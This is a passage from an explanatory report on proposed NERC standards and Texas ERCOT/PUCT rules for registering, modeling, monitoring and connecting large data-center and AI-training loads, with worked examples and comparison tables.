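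The answer changes if the developer leases the whole building and runs its power systems, because the developer then operates the site. Some leases also make the tenant responsible for upkeep, so the landlord owns the site and the tenant maintains it, but NERC defines an owner as an entity that does both. NERC uses the same wording for generator and transmission owners, so the regional entities have presumably dealt with this problem before.

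*Computational Load Accountability Mapping, Top 10 Questions* (2026), by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns companies that ownership, operation, telemetry and control of AI workloads may be split among different organizations, and that the party named in a registration record may not be the one who can make decisions. This is tolerable for grid reliability because the landlord or the cloud company controls the backup power systems that caused the trouble in Virginia, but anyone using the records to look for AI developers would often find their landlords instead.

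Four neighboring data centers, each with 15 MW of connected load and its own 138 kV connection, would have fallen below the April draft's 20 MW threshold, which applied at each connection point. Under the August draft, they would form a 60 MW site if they count as a single location, and their owner would have to register. The August draft can therefore cover sites that the April draft missed, even though its threshold is higher.

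The definition does not specify whether the campus would still count as a single location if a public road ran through it, or if the developer sold two of the buildings to another company. Such details could strongly affect which sites must register in Northern Virginia, where the load points that dropped off the grid in 2024 lost an average of about 25 MW each.

A site with 45 MW of total connected load falls below the 50 MW threshold. But if 45 MW is the site's peak demand, its connected load could well exceed 50 MW, in which case the owner would have to register. NERC does not add up a company's separate sites, so a company with ten data centers in different towns, each with 45 MW of connected load, would not have to register, even though the sites total 450 MW and each could hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

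NERC's existing procedures let a review panel register a company that falls short of the criteria, or excuse one that meets them, depending on the company's importance for reliability. For example, the panel might register a company with a 45 MW site in a fragile part of the network.

Suppose a chemical plant that draws 100 MW shares its land with a 60 MW data center. ERCOT would treat the 160 MW total as a Large Load. Computing makes up 37.5 percent of that total, so the combined site would not be a Large Electronic Load under the draft's 50 percent test. Under NERC's definition, the result depends on where the site ends. The data center alone easily qualifies, but the whole complex does not primarily contain information technology if this is measured by electricity use. The definition sets no percentage for "primarily", which could also be measured by floor area or equipment value.

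A data center that runs entirely on its own turbines, with no connection to the grid, is outside NERC's definition at any size, even though it could train a very large model. NERC has no reason to include it, because a grid fault cannot reach it and it cannot disturb the grid by switching off.

A 500 MW data center that draws from the grid only when its turbines fail would seem to qualify for registration, because the August criteria use a site's total connected load, not the power it normally buys. That makes engineering sense, since the grid might suddenly have to supply the whole site.

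### Registration in Texas

ERCOT tried to register large customers three years before NERC did. In 2023 it proposed NPRR1191, a revision of its market rules that covered how customers with large loads would register, connect and operate, and what information customers of 25 MW or more would have to provide. Until then ERCOT had dealt with such customers mainly through the utilities that connected them, and the proposal would have created a direct relationship.

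ERCOT withdrew the proposal and in 2024 put forward NPRR1234, which kept rules for connecting and modeling large loads but dropped the general registration of customers. Under the version that the PUCT approved in 2025, a customer gives its information to the transmission company, which passes it to ERCOT. A Large Load thus has a formal status in ERCOT's rules, but that status does not make its owner a registered market participant.

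Texas requires cryptocurrency mines to register under a 2023 state law, which the PUCT implemented through a rule adopted in November 2024. The rule covers mines in the ERCOT region that need more than 75 MW in total and can interrupt at least a tenth of their peak demand. Their operators must report the location, ownership and electricity demand of each facility within one working day of connecting. Mines already in operation had until February 1, 2025 to register. The PUCT can impose penalties of up to $25,000 per violation per day.

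The rule shows that a state can quickly build a registry of computing sites with a short form, but it does not cover AI. If the owner of a cryptocurrency mine replaced the mining machines with AI servers, the site would no longer fit the definition, even though it might draw the same power through the same substation.

For sites without a grid connection, the nearest Texas equivalent is the PUCT's registration rule for power generation companies and self-generators. It applies to owners of power plants, including some who use the electricity themselves, and probably covers the owner of a plant that supplies an isolated data center. However, the registration describes the plant, and a separate company that owned the data center would have no duty under the rule.

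### The criteria after the October ballot

The industry voted on the three standards, but Meier's slides show that NERC only took comments on the registration criteria. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* that the standards went to NERC's board after the October ballot.

On October 15, Walton gave the thresholds as 50 MW and 100 kV, unchanged from August. The November filing that Patel later reported probably uses the same thresholds. The detailed wording, including the definition of a single location, is less certain.

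FERC has more influence over the criteria than over the standards, because section 215(f) of the Federal Power Act lets FERC itself propose changes to NERC's rules. A change takes effect once FERC finds it just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest.

As of early December 2026, FERC had not approved the criteria, so NERC could not yet register anyone as a Computational Load Owner or Operator. The standards also depend on that approval. If FERC accepted the standards but sent the criteria back to NERC, utilities would have new duties toward data centers, but data centers would have none toward utilities.

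## What a site must disclose before it is connected

CLO-001, a standard proposed by NERC, would require the owner of a registered site to describe it to the engineers who plan the grid, so that they can simulate it. The standard was pending before FERC in early December 2026. Texas has had its own study process for large loads since 2025, and a state law also requires developers to disclose information about their plans and finances.

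### Why planners simulate a site

Planners simulate short circuits on a computer to find out which data centers will disconnect, because they cannot test this on a live transmission line. Their model covers the whole regional network, and they add each new site to it. If the modeled site behaves differently from the real one, planners may approve an unsafe connection or order unnecessary equipment. They run three kinds of study, each of which requires different facts about the site.

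A steady-state study shows how power flows when nothing is changing. A campus that draws 300 MW at 138 kV takes about 1,255 amperes in each of the line's three phases. The planner checks that no line or transformer would overload, and that voltage would stay within limits, even with any one piece of equipment out of service. The answer depends partly on how the site's demand responds to voltage, for which engineers often use this formula:

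*P* = *P*₀ × [*a*(*V*/*V*₀)² + *b*(*V*/*V*₀) + *c*]

Here *P*₀ is demand at the normal voltage *V*₀, *a* is the share of demand that behaves like a simple electric heater, *b* is the share that draws constant current, and *c* is the share that draws constant power. The three shares add up to 1. At 90 percent of normal voltage, a heater's power falls to 81 percent, but a server's power supply keeps drawing its full power by taking 11 percent more current, which pulls the voltage down further.

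A short-circuit study calculates how much current would flow into a fault, which the circuit breakers must be able to interrupt. Generators on the site can briefly supply several times their rated current to a fault, and large cooling motors also contribute. Power electronics usually supply little more than their normal output.

A dynamic study simulates the grid during a fault, which lasts a fraction of a second, and in the seconds after it. Suppose 240 MW of the campus's demand is served through uninterruptible power supplies that take over when voltage stays below 80 percent for 20 milliseconds. Once voltage has been normal for five seconds, they return the load to the grid over the next ten seconds. A fault that halves the voltage for 50 milliseconds would remove 240 MW of demand from the grid for at least five seconds, after which demand would climb by 24 MW per second. If the site also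 had a counter that disconnected it after three dips in a minute, the third dip could remove the load for hours, but a model without the counter would still show the load returning.

Real sites mix all these components. AESO's *Data Centre Technical and Operating Characteristics*, a questionnaire from Alberta's grid operator, calls for a model that combines heater-type, constant-current and constant-power loads with motors and electronic equipment. The questionnaire also covers backup power supplies for any part of the site, including the cooling, and the answers must agree with the model.

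### CLO-001, step by step

NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) gives the standard's full title as *Computational Load Interconnection, Studies, & Modeling Data*. The steps below follow Meier's summary for ERCOT of the August 2026 draft. The wording NERC filed in November may differ in places.

Transmission owners, distribution providers and generator owners must first write connection requirements specifically for computational loads such as data centers, including a procedure for giving notice of a new site or a qualified change to an existing one. Generator owners are included because a data center can connect through a power plant. In *Project 2026-02 Outreach*, a July presentation, PJM reliability engineer Wharton (2026) notes that the drafting team limited the duty to write these requirements to companies that have or expect such a site.

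Planning coordinators and transmission planners then specify the data they need for their models. They can decide much of the detail themselves, but they must require at least:

- the parameters, settings and capabilities that govern tripping (disconnection from the grid), ride-through and recovery after a disturbance;
- the amount or percentage of information technology infrastructure at the site;
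- the expected uses or behaviors of that infrastructure.

Had this rule applied in Virginia in 2024, planners would have had grounds to demand the limits on the dip counters in advance.

The planners use the data to run steady-state, short-circuit and dynamic studies of each new site, and the owner must cooperate. They repeat the studies if the owner seeks a "qualified change", and each planning coordinator must publish its definition of that term.

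The owner must then update the data at least every 13 months, after a qualified change, and after commissioning if the finished site differs from the plans. Updates made for the last two reasons do not restart the 13-month period. A site that made its regular filing in January 2029 and reported a qualified change that August would still have to make its next regular filing by February 2030.

Finally, the owner must document that the model's adjustable, site-specific parameters represent the design and settings of the equipment in service. NERC calls this model verification. Wharton's slides list this requirement and the minimum data requirements among recent additions to the draft.

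Verification checks only that the numbers in the model match the settings on the equipment. Validation is a stronger test because it compares the model's predictions with what the site did in a real disturbance. A model with every UPS threshold right but no dip counter could still pass verification. Meier reports that a NERC working group was preparing two requests, one for a separate standard on model validation and the reporting of unexpected events, and one covering studies of what happens when a cluster of computational loads disconnects together, as in Virginia. The group planned to deliver both requests by the end of 2026, so binding rules on either would come well after that.

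A presentation published by WECC (2026), the regional entity for the western grid, lists annual transmission planning and electromagnetic transient models as further candidates for later phases. Electromagnetic transient models simulate the electrical waveform itself in very short time steps. They can reveal fast interactions between power electronics that an ordinary dynamic study misses, but they take much more work to build and run.

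Little of CLO-001 is new to utilities. Brinckman traces its language to four existing standards on connection requirements, connection studies, planning data and model verification. Two of them, FAC-001 and FAC-002, already cover "end-user facilities", so NERC proposed to exclude Computational Load Sites from that term so that a company would not be penalized twice for one failure. The larger change is for data center owners, who would have to provide the data under federal law instead of only under a contract with their utility.

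The draft schedule in Wharton's slides appears to give planners and utilities nine months, counted from the first quarter after FERC's approval, to write their specifications. Owners would then have another six months to supply the data. If FERC approved the standard early in 2027 and kept those intervals, the first mandatory filings would be due around the middle of 2028.

### How finely to classify the equipment

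Planners want to know what a site's computers will be used for because different work can produce different patterns of demand. Thousands of chips training one model often compute at the same time and then wait for one another, so their power use can rise and fall together. Power use for inference depends more on when users send requests. A cryptocurrency mine runs steadily but may shut down within seconds when electricity becomes expensive.

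An early draft of the standard, then numbered CLE-001, would have required the quantity or percentage of infrastructure "by infrastructure type", without defining the types. Uptime Institute's *Draft grid rules position data centers as active grid participants* (2026) proposed five:

- standard computing and cloud services;
- standard computing together with AI inference on specialized chips;
- AI inference on graphics processors (GPUs);
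- high-performance computing, most or all of which uses GPUs;
- AI training.

Uptime Institute's suggestion to separate training from inference is notable because the organization is close to the industry. It advises data center operators and took part in NERC's consultation. But its categories mix purposes with types of chip. The same GPUs can train a model one week and serve users the next, and a supercomputer that runs both climate simulations and AI training could fit two categories.

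Meier's summary of the August draft does not mention types of computing equipment. It lists the total amount or share of that equipment as one disclosure and its "expected use(s) or behavior(s)" as another. Because of the word "or", an owner could describe how quickly demand rises and falls without stating what the computers do. That is reasonable for grid planning, since a planner can simulate the swings from their size and speed without knowing their cause.

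But the list is a minimum, and planners can require more, such as the percentage breakdown by use that NERC (2026) recommended in its May alert. One planning coordinator could require that breakdown in its data specification while its neighbor accepted a description of how the load behaves, so whether a campus had to declare that it trains AI would depend on where it was built.

### Qualified changes and the three-year server

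A gas turbine keeps roughly the same capacity and electrical characteristics for decades, but data center operators replace computing equipment every three to seven years, according to Uptime Institute. Rules modeled on those for generators could therefore keep a data center under study almost permanently, with each new generation of chips triggering another study before planners had finished the last.

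Uptime Institute proposes judging changes to a site at its boundary with the grid. The transformers, batteries, uninterruptible power supplies and other equipment there have well-defined characteristics, and a planner could set numerical limits on changes in voltage, frequency and harmonics (distortions of the alternating current's smooth wave). A site that stayed within those limits could replace its servers without a new study. Uptime Institute argues that new computing equipment rarely alters a data center's electrical characteristics, and that the boundary equipment can handle the exceptions.

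The alternative is to define a qualified change by the computing equipment itself, including the type of computing and even the installed firmware and software. Suppose the 300 MW campus replaces every GPU with a newer model but keeps the same peak demand and UPS settings. This would need a study under an equipment definition, but probably not under a boundary definition. If the campus instead kept its GPUs and changed the number of dips its UPS tolerates, the change would be more important, but a definition limited to computing equipment would not cover it. A boundary definition would cover it if it included control settings.

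The boundary approach suits grid reliability better, with two reservations. First, the boundary is not always separate from the computers. Where a data center keeps its batteries in the server racks, replacing the racks may replace the UPS too. Second, whether the equipment at the boundary smooths out a training cluster's swings in power demand has to be measured, and a UPS designed to bridge a power cut may pass most of them through to the grid. A definition that also covered changes of use, as NERC's alert advised, would catch a cloud data center that switched to AI training even if its peak demand stayed the same.

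The 13-month cycle also reduces the problem, because an owner would update its data two to six times in the life of a server, whether or not any change qualified. The planner would learn about new equipment within about a year, but people who rely on the outdated model could draw wrong conclusions in the meantime.

### The Texas study and commissioning plan

In Texas, NPRR1234 and its companion PGRR115, which changed the guide for transmission planning, together set the process for connecting Large Loads. They also require ERCOT and the utilities to represent loads of 25 MW or more individually in their network models.

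The transmission company carries out steady-state, short-circuit and stability studies, the same three kinds that CLO-001 requires, and ERCOT reviews the results. A commissioning plan then sets out how much power the site may draw at each stage and which grid upgrades must come first. The 300 MW campus might start at 100 MW and need a new transformer before it could draw more. ERCOT also collects information about large loads through a data survey.

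Developers have asked for far more power than this process was built to handle. By June 2026 ERCOT was tracking more than 438 gigawatts of large-load requests, nearly 90 percent of them from data centers, Utility Dive reported. That is about five times ERCOT's record demand of roughly 85 gigawatts, set in August 2023. On June 18 the PUCT approved rules for studying projects in groups, starting with one called Batch Zero. Webb (2026) reported in *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers* that the commissioners also reduced the nonrefundable fees developers would have to pay.

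### Senate Bill 6 and rule 25.194

Much of the 438 gigawatts will never be built. A developer that wants one campus can ask several utilities for power and build wherever it gets a connection first, leaving the other utilities with plans for a customer that never arrives. Senate Bill 6 is meant to expose these duplicate requests and make them expensive.

The bill text published by the Texas Legislature requires a large customer to tell its utility whether it is pursuing a substantially similar request elsewhere in the state, if approval of that request would lead it to withdraw, delay or materially change this one. Under that wording, a developer choosing between Texas and Ohio would not have to disclose the Ohio request.

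The PUCT proposed rule 25.194 in March 2026 to put such duties into practice. Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* describes three features of the proposal:

- Customers would disclose similar requests when they sign an intermediate agreement with the utility. A delay of a year or more would count as material.
- Customers would disclose on-site backup generation that could serve at least half of their demand. In an energy emergency, ERCOT could direct them to run it or to reduce their load.
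- Customers would post financial security as cash, a letter of credit from a major American bank with a high credit rating, or a guaranty from a company with an investment-grade rating.

The security would be $50,000 per megawatt, payable before the interconnection study, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026). A developer that later abandoned or reduced its project would forfeit about 80 percent to the utility. For a 300 MW campus, the developer would post $15 million and lose about $12 million if it abandoned the project. That would deter a speculator with an option on land, but a campus of this size costs billions of dollars, so a large technology company might still consider it worth paying to hold places in several queues.

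These terms are from the proposal, on which the PUCT took comments until April 17, and may not be final. The June vote dealt with ERCOT's process for handling requests, and it is unclear whether the vote also settled the terms of rule 25.194. The reduction in nonrefundable fees suggests that the commissioners were willing to soften the financial demands.

### Worked example: a 300 MW training campus in Texas

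A hypothetical campus near Abilene has a peak demand of 300 MW, with 240 MW for servers and 60 MW for cooling and other equipment. It has 200 MW of backup generators and uses all its chips to train AI models. The developer has also applied for power at a similar site near Dallas but would build only one of the two. The table assumes that CLO-001 takes effect as drafted in August and that rule 25.194 keeps its proposed terms.

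| Regime | What the campus files | Does it say anything about AI? |
|---|---|---|
| CLO-001 | UPS thresholds, dip limit, and time and rate of return after a fault | No |
| CLO-001 | 240 MW, or 80 percent, of information technology equipment | Only that the site is mostly for computing |
| CLO-001 | Expected uses or behaviors | Yes, if the owner writes "AI training"; perhaps a hint if it describes swings in demand |
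| CLO-001 | Proof that the model's settings match the equipment | No |
| NPRR1234 and PGRR115 | Location, 300 MW peak demand and data for the network model | No |
| NPRR1234 and PGRR115 | Commissioning plan, such as 100 MW in the first year and 300 MW by the third | No |
| Senate Bill 6 and rule 25.194 | The similar request near Dallas | No |
| Senate Bill 6 and rule 25.194 | 200 MW of backup generation, which exceeds half of demand | No |
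| Senate Bill 6 and rule 25.194 | $15 million in financial security | No |

ERCOT counts data center requests, which shows that it also learns the general type of customer. That information would distinguish the campus from a steelworks but not from a bank's data center.

Only the entry on expected uses or behaviors could explicitly identify the campus as an AI training site. ERCOT is both the grid operator and the planning coordinator for its region, so its data specification would largely determine whether Texas sites have to state their use. If ERCOT adopted the breakdown in NERC's May alert, the campus would have to enter 100 percent for AI training.

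Suppose the owner did so, and two years later switched half the chips to inference. The next regular update, due at most 13 months after the previous one, should show the split. ERCOT's definition of a qualified change would determine whether the owner had to report it sooner. None of the Texas filings in the table would need to change, since the campus would still draw 300 MW through the same substation. The proof of verification would not reveal a false entry either, because it covers the electrical settings in the model and not the work the computers do.

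## What a site must measure and send while it runs

Once a site is running, grid operators need measurements of how it actually behaves, because the planning data filed before connection describes how its owner expects it to behave. NERC's proposed standards CLO-002 and CLO-003, both pending before FERC in early December 2026, would make registered sites responsible for much of this information. ERCOT's rules already require similar measurements in Texas, but make utilities responsible for most of the work.

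### Telemetry and disturbance records

Telemetry is a stream of readings sent to a control room every few seconds while a site is connected. Operators use it to balance the grid and to check that no line is overloaded. A disturbance record is a much finer recording of voltage and current around a fault. It stays in a device at the site or substation until an engineer requests it, perhaps days later, to work out what happened.

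ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2024), which recommended new recorder rules, said that ordinary control-room readings, taken every 4 to 10 seconds, are too infrequent for analyzing events and checking models. A control system that takes an instantaneous reading every four seconds has just over a one percent chance of catching a 50-millisecond voltage dip like those in Virginia.

Slow readings can also understate a loss of load. Suppose such a dip cuts the 300 MW campus's demand to 60 MW for five seconds, and demand then recovers over the next ten. If the control room takes readings every ten seconds, starting one second before the fault, operators would see 300 MW, about 155 MW and then 300 MW. They would conclude that demand had fallen by 145 MW, when it had fallen by 240 MW. Readings every four seconds would probably catch the full drop in demand but would still miss the dip that caused it.

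ERCOT reported that companies had too often been unable to supply data after an event because nobody had maintained the recording equipment or checked that it was running. In other cases, the settings that trigger recording were wrong. Most of these failures involved power plants, but the rules ERCOT wrote in response also cover large loads.

### CLO-002: data, instructions and a line to the control room

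NERC's CLO-002 is titled *Computational Load Operational Data and Communications*. According to Meier, the August draft adapts six existing standards, and its central requirement is that transmission operators, balancing authorities and reliability coordinators each specify the data they need from computing sites, which the sites' owners and operators must then supply.

The specification has to support three tasks: studying in advance whether the grid can get through the next day, monitoring it as it runs, and repeatedly assessing whether it could withstand the loss of another line or power plant from its present state. A data center's hourly forecast for tomorrow would help with the first task, while operators need live readings to monitor the grid.

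CLO-002 leaves grid operators to specify what sites must measure, rather than setting a national list. Uptime Institute said in July that the operators' specifications would set the format, frequency, precision and accuracy of the data, and that sites might send some of it live and some periodically. One operator could comply with the standard by asking for total demand every four seconds, while another could also ask for the output of on-site generators, the amount of load running on batteries and a warning before a large planned change in demand.

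Utilities and power plants already supply data this way under TOP-003 and IRO-010, two standards that also leave the details to whoever needs the data. FERC considered new versions of both in early 2026. Leaving the list open lets a grid operator add a measurement without another ballot and FERC decision. That flexibility is useful when nobody is sure which measurements will matter most, but it makes data from different regions harder to compare. Uptime Institute noted that the draft did not explain how grid bodies should coordinate their requirements, so a site could receive overlapping requests.

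The standard is not yet in force, so no operator has had to issue a specification under it, but some are working on their own technical requirements. CAISO, California's grid operator, covers large computational loads in its *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026) and promises to align its requirements with NERC's. ERCOT's recorder rules are more concrete because they specify which quantities to record and at what sampling rates.

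CLO-002 would also require sites to follow operating instructions. FERC (2015) quotes NERC's definition of an operating instruction, which is a command "to change or preserve the state, status, output, or input" of part of the grid. The command must come from staff who run the grid in real time, and a discussion of options does not count. Wharton lists an amendment that would add Computational Load Sites to the definition. A control room could then order the 300 MW campus to cut its demand by 100 MW, or to stay on backup power until the grid was ready to supply it again.

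NERC's May alert only recommended that sites follow such instructions, so this is a considerable change. The duty probably won't be absolute. TOP-001, one of the standards NERC adapted, excuses a company if it physically cannot carry out an instruction or if doing so would be unsafe, damage equipment or break the law. The version for data centers would presumably keep those exceptions, although companies and grid operators could disagree about what counts as damage to a cluster of servers in the middle of a job.

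The remaining duties concern communication between people. Transmission operators, balancing authorities and the operators of computing sites must be able to reach one another, and must detect when the link has failed. Site staff need initial training in handling spoken instructions. Grid operators normally give these through three-part communication, in which the caller gives the instruction, the recipient repeats it, and the caller confirms that the repetition is correct. This helps catch errors such as a misheard number, which could disconnect the wrong load.

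Uptime Institute described the July draft as stricter. It would have required companies to certify the employees who respond to grid events, report their training status, and have at least one certified employee on site during an event. Meier's summary of the August draft includes the training but not the certification or on-site requirements. NERC may have dropped them, or Meier may have left them out of a short slide. Whether the on-site requirement remains matters to companies that run several data centers from one remote control room.

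Meier also assigns the owner the duty to obey instructions and the operator the duty to maintain communications. If the filed text does the same, a property company that leases its building to a cloud company could be responsible for obeying an instruction that only its tenant can carry out, and the lease would have to address this.

### CLO-003: three kinds of recorder

CLO-003, *Computational Load Protection Coordination & Disturbance Monitoring*, requires three kinds of recording. They are easiest to understand through ERCOT's *Disturbance Monitoring and System Protection* (2026), which defines similar equipment for Texas.

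- A sequence of events recorder logs when circuit breakers open and close, so that engineers can reconstruct the order in which things happened.
- A fault recorder samples voltage and current many times within each cycle, for a short period around a fault.
- A dynamic disturbance recorder takes fewer readings over a longer time, to show how voltage, frequency and power recover or oscillate.

Under the August draft that Meier summarizes, the site's owner must log the breakers on its own equipment, including those for the site's main electrical connections and, where they exist, its main transformer, generators and voltage-support devices. The fault and dynamic recorders belong on the high-voltage side of the main transformer, or at the point where the site's supplies meet, and must cover all three phases of the alternating current.

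Whoever owns the main transformer is responsible for the fault and dynamic recordings. If the 300 MW campus owns it, the campus must provide all three kinds of record. If the local utility owns it, the utility provides the fault and dynamic recordings, and the campus only has to log its own breakers. The transformer might also belong to the owner of a neighboring power plant, who would then be responsible for those recordings. The company responsible for a recorder must keep its clock synchronized and supply the data on request.

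NERC took this arrangement from PRC-028, its recorder standard for solar, wind and battery plants. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-028-1* (2024) divides the responsibility between transmission owners and generator owners. Putting the duty on the company that can reach the equipment makes sense, but it also means that different companies could hold the most detailed records for two neighboring data centers of the same size.

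According to Uptime Institute, the July draft required clocks to be accurate to within one millisecond of Coordinated Universal Time, the world's reference time, and data to remain retrievable for 20 calendar days. NERC may have changed either figure before filing the standard in November. Uptime Institute itself advised data centers to keep recordings of grid events for at least three years.

Timestamps accurate to one millisecond, about a seventeenth of a cycle, are good enough to put events at dozens of sites in order. They are less useful for comparing the angle of the voltage wave at two places, which engineers do to study how power swings across a region, because an error of one millisecond shifts the angle by 21.6 degrees.

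The August draft also specifies how the fault and dynamic recorders must perform. ERCOT's requirements for solar, wind and battery plants indicate what current equipment can do. New fault recorders at those plants must take at least 64 samples per cycle, or 3,840 per second, and save at least two seconds of data. The plants' continuous recorders must produce 60 readings per second.

These recordings would show how much load a site lost and when, but not always why. A UPS can switch servers to backup power electronically, without opening the breakers that CLO-003 covers, so the breaker log might be empty even though the recorder at the transformer showed a 240 MW drop. Engineers would still have to ask the owner for its UPS logs. The event-reporting standard that Meier expects in a later phase would also require companies to find the root cause and develop a remedy.

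The other half of CLO-003 might help before an event. It requires the owner to have a process for setting and revising the site's protection systems. Uptime Institute understood this to mean regularly reviewing how the equipment responds in sequence to a disturbance or power cut, which would include the dip counters. But grid engineers usually use "protection system" to mean relays and the sensors, wiring, batteries and communications that make them work, so a counter in a UPS's software may not qualify. The filed wording matters a good deal because the Virginia loss came largely from such counters.

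If a recorder fails, the responsible company must restore it and submit a corrective action plan. Wharton's slides from July appear to give companies three years to equip half of their existing sites with recorders, and until January 1, 2032 to equip the rest. The slides seem to phase in the operating data and communications duties much sooner, over roughly 9 to 15 months counted from the quarter after FERC's approval.

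### The recorders ERCOT can already require

ERCOT can order recorders at any site with a peak demand of 75 MW or more, but its operating guide does not require them at every such site. When ERCOT orders one, the transmission or distribution company that serves the site must have it installed. The company has 18 months for fault and event recorders and two years for phasor measurement units, which take precisely timed readings of voltage and current. If the company finds the work infeasible, it can explain why to ERCOT in writing.

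ERCOT may also order a recorder at a smaller site where a fault has caused an abnormal trip or an immediate change in load of at least 20 MW. A 40 MW data center that dropped 25 MW after a lightning strike would qualify.

The fault recorder must take at least 16 samples per cycle, or 960 per second, and its clock must be accurate to within two milliseconds. Each recording must last at least 60 cycles, or one second, including at least two cycles before the trigger. For a load, the recording must cover the voltage on the transmission equipment serving the site and the current at each of the site's connections. The utility must also have records of the associated transmission breakers, which are separate from the breakers inside the data center.

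A fault recorder that does not run continuously must start when voltage on any phase stays below 85 percent of normal for two cycles or longer. All six dips in Virginia would have started it. It must also start when currents are unusually high or protective relays operate. It does not have to start when only demand falls, so if a data center disconnected because of a voltage dip to 88 percent of normal, the recorder might save nothing. Utilities may add triggers without ERCOT's approval.

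The phasor measurement unit fills that gap because it records continuously, at 30 readings or more per second. From its readings, engineers can calculate the power *P* that a site draws:

*P* = *V*₁*I*₁cos *θ*₁ + *V*₂*I*₂cos *θ*₂ + *V*₃*I*₃cos *θ*₃

*V* is the voltage between each phase and neutral, *I* is the current in that phase, and *θ* is the angle between the two waves. On the campus's 138 kV line, *V* is about 79.7 kV. If each phase carries 1,255 amperes and *θ* is zero, each delivers 100 MW and the three together deliver 300 MW. After a fault, the unit would take 30 measurements a second throughout the recovery, whereas a one-second fault recording would end before the load began to return.

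The guide is inconsistent about the timing of these units. It describes phasor measurement as accurate to around a microsecond, but a later paragraph allows clocks to be off by up to two milliseconds, an error of up to 43 degrees in the voltage angle. That would spoil a comparison of angles between distant sites, but not the calculation of a site's power, since the same clock times both voltage and current.

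ERCOT originally wanted some phasor units to stream their data to its control center. In comments on the proposal, the transmission company Oncor recommended dealing with sending the data separately. Under the current guide, owners of the units that serve loads are to store the readings locally. ERCOT therefore has to ask for them, and the owner has seven days to respond unless ERCOT grants an extension.

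Data from recent equipment must remain available for 20 days, and data from fault and event recorders installed before June 2024 for ten. ERCOT has to notice an event fairly quickly, because recordings that nobody requests can disappear after that. A company that supplies data for an event analysis must keep that data for three years. Owners must check the stored data at least every 60 days or install an automatic alarm for failures. When they find a failure, they have 90 days to repair the equipment or send ERCOT a plan.

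Utilities and plant owners had to have at least half of the newly required recorders in place by August 2026. ERCOT still has good reason to want the rest. In slides for a June workshop, ERCOT (2026) reported that computing sites were still dropping off the grid during fairly common disturbances, and that some individual loads exceeded 1,000 MW.

### Live readings from loads in Texas

If a data center only buys power, its utility does most of the measuring. Equipment at the substation measures power flow, voltage and breaker positions, and the transmission company sends the readings to ERCOT at the intervals of several seconds described above. The readings show the site's total draw but do not separate servers from cooling, and they do not normally show whether part of the site is running on batteries.

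Operators also need to know which substation readings belong to a data center. If a data center and a small town share a substation, the total could fall by 30 MW because the data center switched to its UPS or because a storm cut off the town. ERCOT's *Interconnection Requirements for Large Loads* (2024) extends the 25 MW modeling rule in NPRR1234 to the model that ERCOT uses to run the grid, as well as to planning. This makes the sites easier to locate, but it does not itself add meters or speed up readings.

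Billing uses another set of measurements. ERCOT's metering rules distinguish between real-time metering by market representatives, metering by transmission and distribution companies, and settlement meters that ERCOT reads itself (ERCOT, 2024). Billing data adds up energy over 15-minute intervals, so a brief loss of load barely changes it. If the 300 MW campus lost 240 MW for ten seconds, its energy use for the interval would fall by less than one percent.

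Customers that sell flexibility deal more directly with the control room. They can register as Load Resources and earn money by changing their demand when the grid needs it. ERCOT (2026) divides Load Resources into two types in its June slides on load flexibility.

A Controllable Load Resource is a load whose consumption ERCOT can directly raise or lower through the same software that dispatches power plants. It must send real-time telemetry because ERCOT needs to know how much power it is drawing in order to dispatch it. Its market representative, which ERCOT calls a qualified scheduling entity, handles this data. The load can offer energy and several kinds of reserve. Sites of less than 10 MW each can also join together in this category if they are in the same pricing zone.

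A Non-Controllable Load Resource changes its demand in response to an electronic instruction, or when a relay detects that frequency has fallen too low. ERCOT cannot continuously adjust that demand. A cryptocurrency mine that can shut down in seconds but cannot hold its demand at a precise level would fit this category.

Selling flexibility is voluntary, so a data center's size does not determine how much live data it sends. A 100 MW cryptocurrency mine registered as a Controllable Load Resource may send ERCOT more live data than a 1,000 MW campus that only buys power. CLO-002 could remove that difference, because ERCOT could write a specification requiring live readings from every registered site, whether or not it sells flexibility.

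The table lists the data streams in Texas and those NERC has proposed. The clock accuracy and retention periods for CLO-003 come from the July draft.

| Data stream | Quantity | Resolution | Point of measurement | Retention | Recipient | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas telemetry, ordinary large load | Power, voltage, breaker positions | About 4 to 10 seconds | Substation serving the site | None set in the recorder rules | Transmission company, then ERCOT | In force |
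| Texas telemetry, Controllable Load Resource | Consumption and other data for dispatch | Real time | The load, through its market representative | None set in the recorder rules | ERCOT | In force for loads that choose this role |
| Texas event recorder | Positions of transmission breakers | Each change, timed to 2 milliseconds | Breakers serving the site | 20 days; 3 years once supplied | ERCOT, on request | In force where ERCOT orders it |
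| Texas fault recorder | Voltage and current in each phase | 960 samples per second for at least 1 second | Transmission equipment and the site's connections | 20 days; 3 years once supplied | ERCOT, on request | In force where ERCOT orders it |
| Texas phasor measurement unit | Size and angle of voltage and current | At least 30 readings per second, continuously | Transmission equipment and the site's connections | 20 days; 3 years for event analysis | ERCOT, on request | In force where ERCOT orders it |
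| CLO-002 operating data | Chosen by each grid operator | Chosen by each grid operator | Chosen by each grid operator | No national period identified | Transmission operator, balancing authority, reliability coordinator | Filed, pending at FERC |
| CLO-003 event recorder | Positions of the owner's breakers | Each change, timed to 1 millisecond | Inside the site | 20 days | Grid bodies, on request | Filed, pending at FERC |
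| CLO-003 fault recorder | Electrical measurements in each phase | Many samples per cycle | High side of the main transformer, or common connection point | 20 days | Grid bodies, on request | Filed, pending at FERC |
| CLO-003 dynamic recorder | Slower changes in each phase | Less fine than the fault recorder, over a longer period | High side of the main transformer, or common connection point | 20 days | Grid bodies, on request | Filed, pending at FERC |

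## Staying connected through voltage and frequency disturbances

Recorders can show how much demand a data center dropped during a fault, but they can't keep it connected. Since August 1, 2026, ERCOT has required new data centers and cryptocurrency mines in Texas to "ride through" brief disturbances, which means staying connected and quickly returning to normal consumption. NERC left ride-through out of its first three standards and plans to add it later.

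### Why a short dip can disconnect a site

A server's power supply draws more current as voltage falls, taking 143 percent of its usual current at 70 percent of normal voltage and 200 percent at 50 percent. In a data center, the extra current flows through the rectifier, the part of a UPS that converts alternating current to direct current. When the rectifier reaches its limit, the UPS stops drawing from the grid and runs the servers on batteries.

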